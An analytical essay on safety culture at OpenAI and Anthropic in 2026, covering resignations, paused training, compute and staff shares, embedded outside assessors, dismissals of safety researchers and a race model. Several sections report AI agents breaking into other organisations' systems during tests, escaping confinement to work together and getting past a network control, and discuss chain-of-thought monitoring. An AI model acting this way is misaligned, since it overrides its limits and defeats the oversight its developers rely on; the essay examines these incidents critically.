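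Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, according to a Chinese version of his essay in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. He added that staff were so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for such changes, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace.

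OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This does not really contradict Robinson's complaint that the company finds too many serious problems only after an accident, because pausing still depends on finding the problem in time.

Robinson was unusually well placed to see what OpenAI knew before each launch. But his essay is one person's account, written to persuade, and his general judgement of the culture is hard to check. His claim about colleagues' experience is easier to test, because OpenAI could publish how many of its safety staff have worked in aviation or nuclear power.

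One argument for iterative deployment, or releasing systems in steps, is that developers predict misuse badly. When OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, an early language model, its staff worried most about political disinformation. In 2022 the company reported a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products, and said it had not anticipated some of what it found. Longer internal testing might have improved the defences against disinformation but missed the spam. Releasing in steps also gives schools, courts and other companies time to adjust to a moderately capable system before a much more capable one arrives. A developer that worked in secret for five years and then released everything at once would have fewer failures before the release, but might then have a far worse one.

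Robinson could accept all of that and still be right about what should happen now. Suppose each failure teaches a developer enough to prevent 20 units of later harm, but does three times as much damage as the one before. If the first does 1 unit of damage, the next two do 3 and 9, so all three prevent more harm than they do. The fourth does 27 units, which is more than its lesson prevents, although the developer learns just as much from it. If a failure is irreversible, there is no later release in which to use the lesson.

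The disagreement therefore depends on how fast the damage from a single failure is growing. Robinson pointed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that failures have become more serious, but it happened during an internal evaluation, before any release. The usual argument for iterative deployment, that the public finds uses and flaws that testers miss, cannot justify a failure that happens before release. Stricter control over internal tests would have helped, but a slower release would not. A developer can adopt such control and still deploy its products iteratively.

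Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, though he maintained that he still gave safety priority. The remark could mean that he cares about the danger but dislikes the methods or the people who have dominated the field, and many AI researchers would agree with him about that. But a safety researcher at OpenAI deciding whether to object to a launch has to guess how he will react, without a long discussion of what he meant. On Schein's view, she should pay more attention to what he did the last time someone objected than to this remark.

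### What OpenAI held back

He allowed a flagship product to miss its release date. On 28 September 2026, five days before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its most capable public model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

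This is good evidence that OpenAI does not release everything it builds. The company gave up, at least for a time, a product that customers would have paid for, and its researchers' warnings seem to have influenced the decision. It is less clear that the company acted to protect outsiders, because an agent that ignores its limits may delete a customer's files or attack another company's computers, and either could bring lawsuits and lost contracts. The summer's incidents had already led OpenAI to pause some training, so its leaders also had an unusually clear idea of how another failure would hurt the company. A better test of its priorities would be whether it released a model that worked well for every paying customer but made it somewhat easier for a stranger to build a weapon.

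OpenAI has also reportedly shifted between 5% and 10% of its compute to safety. If that happened, it was a substantial commitment, because compute used for safety research cannot also train or run a product. After 2023, though, it seems fair to ask OpenAI what total the percentage is based on, what work counts as safety, and who can take the compute back when a product team runs short.

### Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026

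In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) called for laws to slow the most advanced AI development and announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. He wrote that stopping altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies needed to slow down enough to steer safely.

The company's best-known step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to make its models behave more reliably. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

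Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company had postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while testing continued. As an experiment, after training a model that advanced its capabilities, it would also wait 14 days before using that model to help develop a stronger one.

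These steps go well beyond a statement of values, but outsiders have trouble checking most of them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew the original date for pretraining and only it will know when pretraining begins. The post also found that the company's October prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors, saying that Anthropic had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The blogger took this as a sign that the November announcement repackaged old news. The prospectus is also the best outside evidence that the delay was real, because a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus, as the blogger concedes.

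It is harder to say how much the delay cost. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two further models on 9 November, so customers had new products to buy. Any lost revenue would come later, when the next model arrives at least six weeks after it otherwise would have. Investors did not seem worried. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A stock-index company was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay. But it does not support Roberto Tallarita's prediction that the market would punish safety decisions that hurt profits.

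Anthropic also benefits from protecting its model weights. A rival or foreign government that stole them could misuse the model, which would harm others, but it would also have obtained Anthropic's most valuable asset without paying for it. A company with no concern for outsiders would still spend a good deal to prevent theft. The work on alignment is better evidence of concern for others, although customers want reliable models too.

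The delay also looks smaller beside the company's recent speed. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company had stopped all such progress for six weeks and worked at the doubled rate for the other 46 weeks of a year, it would have made as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old rate. It actually stopped much less, since IANS reports that smaller research projects continued. Amodei measured the delay against the competition, and called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both comparisons are fair, because six weeks may be a real sacrifice of competitive position and still hardly change how quickly the technology advances.

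Amodei also recommended that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models to build stronger ones. Anthropic was trying a 14-day wait. His position is consistent if he thinks that a company acting alone can manage only a short wait, but Anthropic's practice still falls well short of the policy its chief executive believes to be right. The 14-day rule exempts safety and security work, so its effect will depend on how staff classify projects that could count as either exempt or restricted work. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside the company, could check this from records of who used the model and for what. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

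Outside reactions varied with how dangerous the writer thought AI was. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, addressed Amodei's claim that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thought that the company sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes did not, and sometimes had no choice. That seems a fair reading of the record. Amodei's main example is that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and outsiders can't tell how much of that time Anthropic would have needed anyway.

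### What shares of staff and compute can measure

A percentage of compute means little without a total. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", which was a fixed amount. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year, promises its safety team 20 units every year, and triples its total each year. This is the most generous way to read such a promise:

| Year | Total compute | Safety team's 20 units as a share | What 5% of the total would be |
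|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 15 |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 45 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 135 |

By the fourth year the company could keep its promise while giving safety less than 1% of its compute. A different company that gave safety only 5% of its current total would be providing nearly seven times as much. OpenAI's reported 5% to 10% in 2026 could therefore be far more computing power than the 20% it promised in 2023. The amount matters more if a safety team needs a certain level of compute to test an idea, but the share may be the better guide if the team has to keep up with ever larger models.

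The quality of the compute matters too, if the New Yorker's account of old machines is right. Timing also matters, because a team that can use the chips only when no product team wants them will get a decent amount of compute over a year but may get none in the week before a launch, when its tests could still change the decision to launch.

Headcounts have similar problems. Moving 100 people changed the work of about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but many of those employees work in sales, finance or support. If the teams that train and run the models had 1,000 people (a hypothetical figure), the move would have taken a tenth of their staff. Each engineer who moves from training to security adds to safety work and also slows down the next model. Hiring 100 safety staff from outside would raise the safety headcount just as much without slowing down the next model.

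Companies also decide what counts as safety work, so the same total may include engineers who stop a chatbot from insulting customers, protect the company's computers from thieves, or study whether a model is deceiving its testers. The first two kinds of work are useful, but a purely commercial company would also pay for them. Kokotajlo's count at OpenAI covered only people working on the dangers of very advanced AI, so it could fall by nearly half while the company employed many others on everyday safety problems.

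Even an accurate count of safety staff doesn't show how much authority they have. Ten people who can stop a launch may affect a company's risk-taking more than 200 who write reports that managers can ignore. A large team can also be a sign of trouble, if the company needs so many people because it keeps building systems it doesn't know how to control. A small team may be enough where engineers throughout the company do their own safety work, which a headcount would miss.

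The shares of staff and compute devoted to safety are therefore better for following one company over time than for comparing two, if the company's definitions stay the same. A sudden fall needs an explanation, as did OpenAI's large losses of safety staff in 2024. A rise shows only that safety received more resources, which may still be less than the danger requires.

The requests that managers refuse would reveal more about a developer's actual priorities than its leaders' statements do. A developer could record every request for compute from its safety and product teams, including how long each team waited and how much it received, and let an outside assessor compare the two teams' records for the month before a major launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could keep such a record, since the company's framework already makes that executive responsible for ensuring that enough resources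 go to carrying out the policy. The reports that OpenAI's superalignment team asked for chips and was repeatedly refused are closer to this kind of evidence than the company's 20% compute pledge.

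## How AI developers respond to failures and objections

During tests in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Schein expected staff to learn what leaders value from how those leaders react to a crisis, and both companies had to react partly in public. The evidence is a set of case reports, and the companies wrote much of the record themselves. The reports can show what each company did, but not whether different leaders or pay would have changed it.

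### Who noticed OpenAI's failures

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably caused it. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, criticised OpenAI for admitting its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral observers, and the criticism seems slightly unfair, since OpenAI apparently did not know of its role before 20 July. But OpenAI also failed, for a week after the attack ended, to work out that hundreds of its agents had broken into another company. Koch adds that OpenAI had already caught the agents escaping their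 confinement to work together, and still did not monitor their reasoning.

Outsiders noticed several other failures first. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test. Koch lists further incidents involving a German-language wiki, websites of US government agencies and a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

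OpenAI was late in telling the Australian government about the Medicare incident, and later admitted that its response was "not good enough". Altman said of the company's delays in general that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked". The managers of a health website have no reason to check what an agent read or changed until someone tells them it was there. A company could send them a short warning at once and a full account later, when it can be more accurate.

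By late September OpenAI was disclosing at least some failures faster. On 20 September an agent got past a network control during training, and the company reported it by 25 September. At about the same time, it disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, at least several weeks earlier.

In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court had tested these allegations. A high count may partly reflect a more thorough search, as in Edmondson's hospital units.

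### What each company paused

OpenAI's leaders interrupted valuable work. On 7 August the company paused any internal work on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, that did not meet stricter new controls. On 18 August, Axios reported, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

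Twenty-three days after that run restarted, the agent got past the network control. OpenAI stopped the affected training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, said the failure of 20 September triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to the probing of government websites.

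OpenAI may have fixed other flaws during the August pause, and it may have caught the September failure because it was watching more closely. But it evidently restarted before its controls were good enough. This fits Robinson's complaint that OpenAI finds some problems only through accidents.

OpenAI said it would end the September pause only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. A condition suits this kind of problem better than a fixed number of weeks, because nobody knows in advance how long a repair will take. However, OpenAI would decide for itself when it was confident enough, so a product team that wanted the pause to end would have had a reason to argue for a low standard.

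Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In a post on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers off their usual work.

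How much Anthropic gave up with this move depends on how long the engineers were away and which products were delayed. Halting the external evaluations prevented further accidents of the same kind, but a company that stops testing its models' hacking skills takes longer to learn how dangerous the models have become.

Anthropic announced its own breaches, while a victim announced OpenAI's, so Anthropic looks more candid. But unless Anthropic told the three organisations privately, one of them could have gone three months or more without knowing that Anthropic's models had breached it in April. The Hugging Face attack may have prompted Anthropic to search its old records. If so, its disclosure shows only that it was willing to admit failures once a rival was already in trouble, which is easier than being the first to admit them.

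### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI allowed METR to investigate the attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team consisted of two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit. OpenAI initially gave them only two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they admitted was significantly worse than human researchers'.

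OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, reports that Mia Glaese, the head of OpenAI's safety teams, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he had warned internally that METR would not get enough access.

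Despite these limits, METR published a detailed report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, that was embarrassing for OpenAI. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing outside access, which it could have refused. The report also had a large effect outside the company. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, called it a shock and resigned days later with a public warning about the danger of AI.

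### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. About five weeks after the report appeared, the company dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The background was a dispute about whether people would still be able to read AI models' reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can check this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The three wanted AI companies to agree not to use designs that hide it. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's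 chief scientist called the report "confused", and within weeks the company announced an investigation into the leak.

Security staff called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired for the Hugging Face inquiry. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

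In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They argued that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry while it was under way, and that dismissing people for conduct that had recently been normal left everyone else unsure what was allowed. They said colleagues had become afraid to speak. In a separate post, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

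OpenAI's research leaders replied the day after the letter appeared, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that.

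The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Both accept that the three worked with outside safety researchers as part of their jobs, and that Korbak and Balesni used Signal, which OpenAI had not approved. Both say people argued openly about safety at OpenAI before the dismissals. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and was glad to be allowed to say so. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included embedding outside assessors and keeping models' reasoning readable.

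OpenAI and the three employees it dismissed disagree about whether the three broke a clear rule. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Balesni says that he removed company secrets from the proposal he sent to Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. The two sides also disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak says the company told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

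Wang says OpenAI told her the reason in her case was repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

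OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the three mishandled, which policies they broke, or what the further breach of trust was. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, and these might include the trade secrets at issue. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI could settle one part of the dispute fairly easily by publishing the rules on working with outside assessors that applied in July and August, with their dates, so that readers could judge how clear they were.

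### How a justified dismissal can silence people

Even if OpenAI is right that the three did something any careful employer would punish, their colleagues can see only that three of the company's most outspoken safety researchers lost their jobs on the same afternoon.

In an invented example, an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that her company quietly punishes people for working closely with outside critics. She thinks that such a company would have a 50% chance of producing a dismissal like this one, and that a fair company would have a 10% chance, because fair companies sometimes have to dismiss outspoken people too. After the dismissal, she should put the chance that hers is the punishing kind at

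(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 56%

She has reasoned correctly from what she can observe, even if the company did nothing wrong.

A second engineer might believe the company's account completely and still become more cautious. If she does not know which rule her colleagues broke, she can't be sure she isn't breaking it herself. Suppose she has $2 million in unvested shares, and her estimate of the chance that she would lose her job over a frank talk with an assessor rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Her expected loss from the conversation, for which she gets no compensation, then rises from $2,000 to $20,000.

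In his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz argued that staff learn very little from OpenAI saying it welcomes criticism, because it would say so whether or not it did. He thinks the company has to make a sacrifice or give some other credible sign that outside safety work won't damage anyone's career. It might do this by promoting an outspoken critic, or by asking a committee that does not report to the managers involved to review the evidence and publish its verdict without the details.

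The evidence that the dismissals have silenced people is weak. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he is a party to the dispute, and people who sympathise with him are more likely to call him. OpenAI's history does make such fear more plausible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI denies this. Many employees also remember the exit agreements that threatened former staff's equity.

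### What "employee-like access" turned out to mean

Embedded assessors can look for problems themselves, so less could depend on any one employee daring to speak up. Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would accept such assessors. Altman made the same promise that day, and Koch quotes him calling "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea.

*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says that in October both OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish, and that Anthropic then became more open in negotiations. Earlier, in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of a post by METR (2026) about one of its models. Readers of a post approved this way cannot know what the company would have refused to approve.

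Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a six-person METR team had begun work inside the company. The team received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the company's models. Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

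OpenAI announced its terms a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with separate agreements for four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may later assess its monitoring. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

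| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Talking to staff | As a colleague would, outside the excluded categories | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
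| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, defined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly.

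In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to such criticism by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower than Anthropic's, since Anthropic faced the same problem a month earlier.

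The rules about conversations matter most for learning which priorities a company acts on. Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list wants to tell Apollo Research that her manager told her to skip a test. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking with her in any depth, so the company would learn that she had come forward. Apollo then could not publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. American pilots, by contrast, report to a body that removes their names before the regulator sees the reports.

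The confirmation rule reasonably stops an assessor from publishing one employee's mistaken rumour as a finding. As a safeguard, Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will likewise report what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. Outsiders would therefore be able to see a pattern of refusals, even if they never learned the facts behind it.

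Both companies have good reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a company that lets outsiders see its methods has to rely on their security as well as its own. Anthropic excluded model architecture out of the same fear. But architecture helps determine whether people can read a model's reasoning, which is what the dismissed researchers were arguing about, so METR may be unable to examine one of the more important safety questions directly.

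OpenAI's pilots are still a large improvement on the Hugging Face inquiry. Six people have about 500 working days between them over four months, while the three investigators had at most 18 days on site. Shorter exercises have also revealed real problems. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer at the time of the attack, ran the test and found several new weaknesses, as METR had at Anthropic in March. METR said OpenAI redacted some of its October findings.

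Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements for similar reasons but noted that none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The assessors will mostly study how models behave, not how managers handle a failed test or a request for a delay. Anthropic's agreement comes closer to covering this, because METR may publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices.

Some assessors are also more independent than others. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and workspace. Goodfire's independence is less clear; Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, so an organisation that publishes harsh findings risks losing its place,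 and one that hopes for a contract has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Legal protection and willingness to speak

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the most specific protection for AI whistleblowers in the United States. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The act also limits developers' contracts with safety staff, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

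The Act would not clearly have covered what the three researchers did. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the authority to act. That list does not include outside organisations such as METR. Most product engineers also fall outside the Act, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a supervisor. An intrusion like the one in Australia would probably fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

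Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects some public disclosures, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers nationally, including some who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

Legal protection helps less when the employer can give a different reason for a dismissal. Under California's Act, an employee has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway. This rule is fairly generous to employees, but a case may take years, and an engineer who wins will have spent them publicly fighting a company that other employers may want as a customer or partner.

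No frontier developer appears to publish survey results on whether its staff feel able to object. The nearest substitute is a petition that Wang and others promoted, which asked the US government to slow AI development. Korbak and colleagues report 394 signatories from OpenAI, roughly a tenth of its staff. Wang guessed that the total of nearly 1,400 was 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. So before the dismissals, many people were willing to disagree with their industry in public. But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than telling one's manager that a particular launch should wait.

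A useful survey would ask staff whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves in the past six months, and why. Someone outside the company would have to collect the answers, since people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to say so on a company form. Assessors could also count how many employees outside the approved list ask to talk to them, though a low count might mean either that staff have little to report or that they have decided that speaking up is too risky.

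## Whether competition overrides a developer's culture

Some critics of AI companies would expect little to change if a developer paid its risk evaluators in cash, protected everyone who objected to a launch, and gave its safety teams all the compute they asked for. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which only large technology companies and investors can supply. In their view, these funders will back whichever developer they expect to earn the most. A developer that gives up much speed for safety will therefore get less money and fewer chips, build worse models, and lose its best researchers to rivals. Eventually only companies that act like profit-maximisers will remain at the frontier, whatever their founders believe.

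The most commonly cited example is OpenAI in November 2023. Its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. The episode shows that a board's legal powers have little effect if the staff and the main supplier of compute side with the person it has dismissed. It is weaker evidence that cautious developers lose out in the market, because the board accused Altman of a lack of candour and did not present his dismissal as a safety decision.

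Selection of this kind also takes time. If hundreds of restaurants compete and the badly run ones close each year, the survivors soon look alike. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and some have enough money to survive several bad years. So the argument depends heavily on how fast a careful developer would fall behind and how its rivals would respond.

### A race in which safety costs speed

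*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the worry about rivals as a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

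A team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. A team with an enmity of 1 dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 does not care which team succeeds.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than losing, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it might have won anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

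s = μ/(e·n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

The result changes if every team knows the others' capabilities, because the strongest team can then take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If it leads the second team by 0.3 and e is 0.5, it will choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1 to it, or 0.3 on average. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success worth 0.5 to it, which is also 0.3 on average, so it has no reason to overtake.

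The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is always safest when nobody knows any team's capability. With one exception, it is more dangerous with five teams than with two, at either level of enmity and whatever the teams know. The exception occurs when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With the relative importance of capability (μ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

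All the teams in the model are alike, so Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a single team with a more careful culture, but the model's rules can be used to work out what would happen. Suppose one team in the two-team race with a 50% chance of disaster publicly commits to complete safety. Its rival can now win without cutting as many corners, so the rival's best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, where 1 is complete safety. The careful team's chance of winning falls from a half to a third, but the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The careful team also benefits, because its chance of winning safely rises from a quarter to a third.

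When there are four rivals, however, they keep racing one another. The chance of disaster falls only from 80% to about 75%, and the careful team almost never wins. The objection to studying culture is therefore much stronger with four rivals than with one. Even with one rival, the commitment has to be believable, because once the rival has relaxed, the careful team would gain by secretly cutting its own safety to about 0.7.

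The model's result depends mainly on three assumptions: the first team to finish wins everything, so second place is worth nothing in itself; each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others; and precautions can only slow a team down. Real developers sell competing AI systems at the same time, watch each other's releases, and have some customers who will pay more for a system that behaves reliably. The model therefore fits a final race towards a decisive technology better than it fits the market of 2026.

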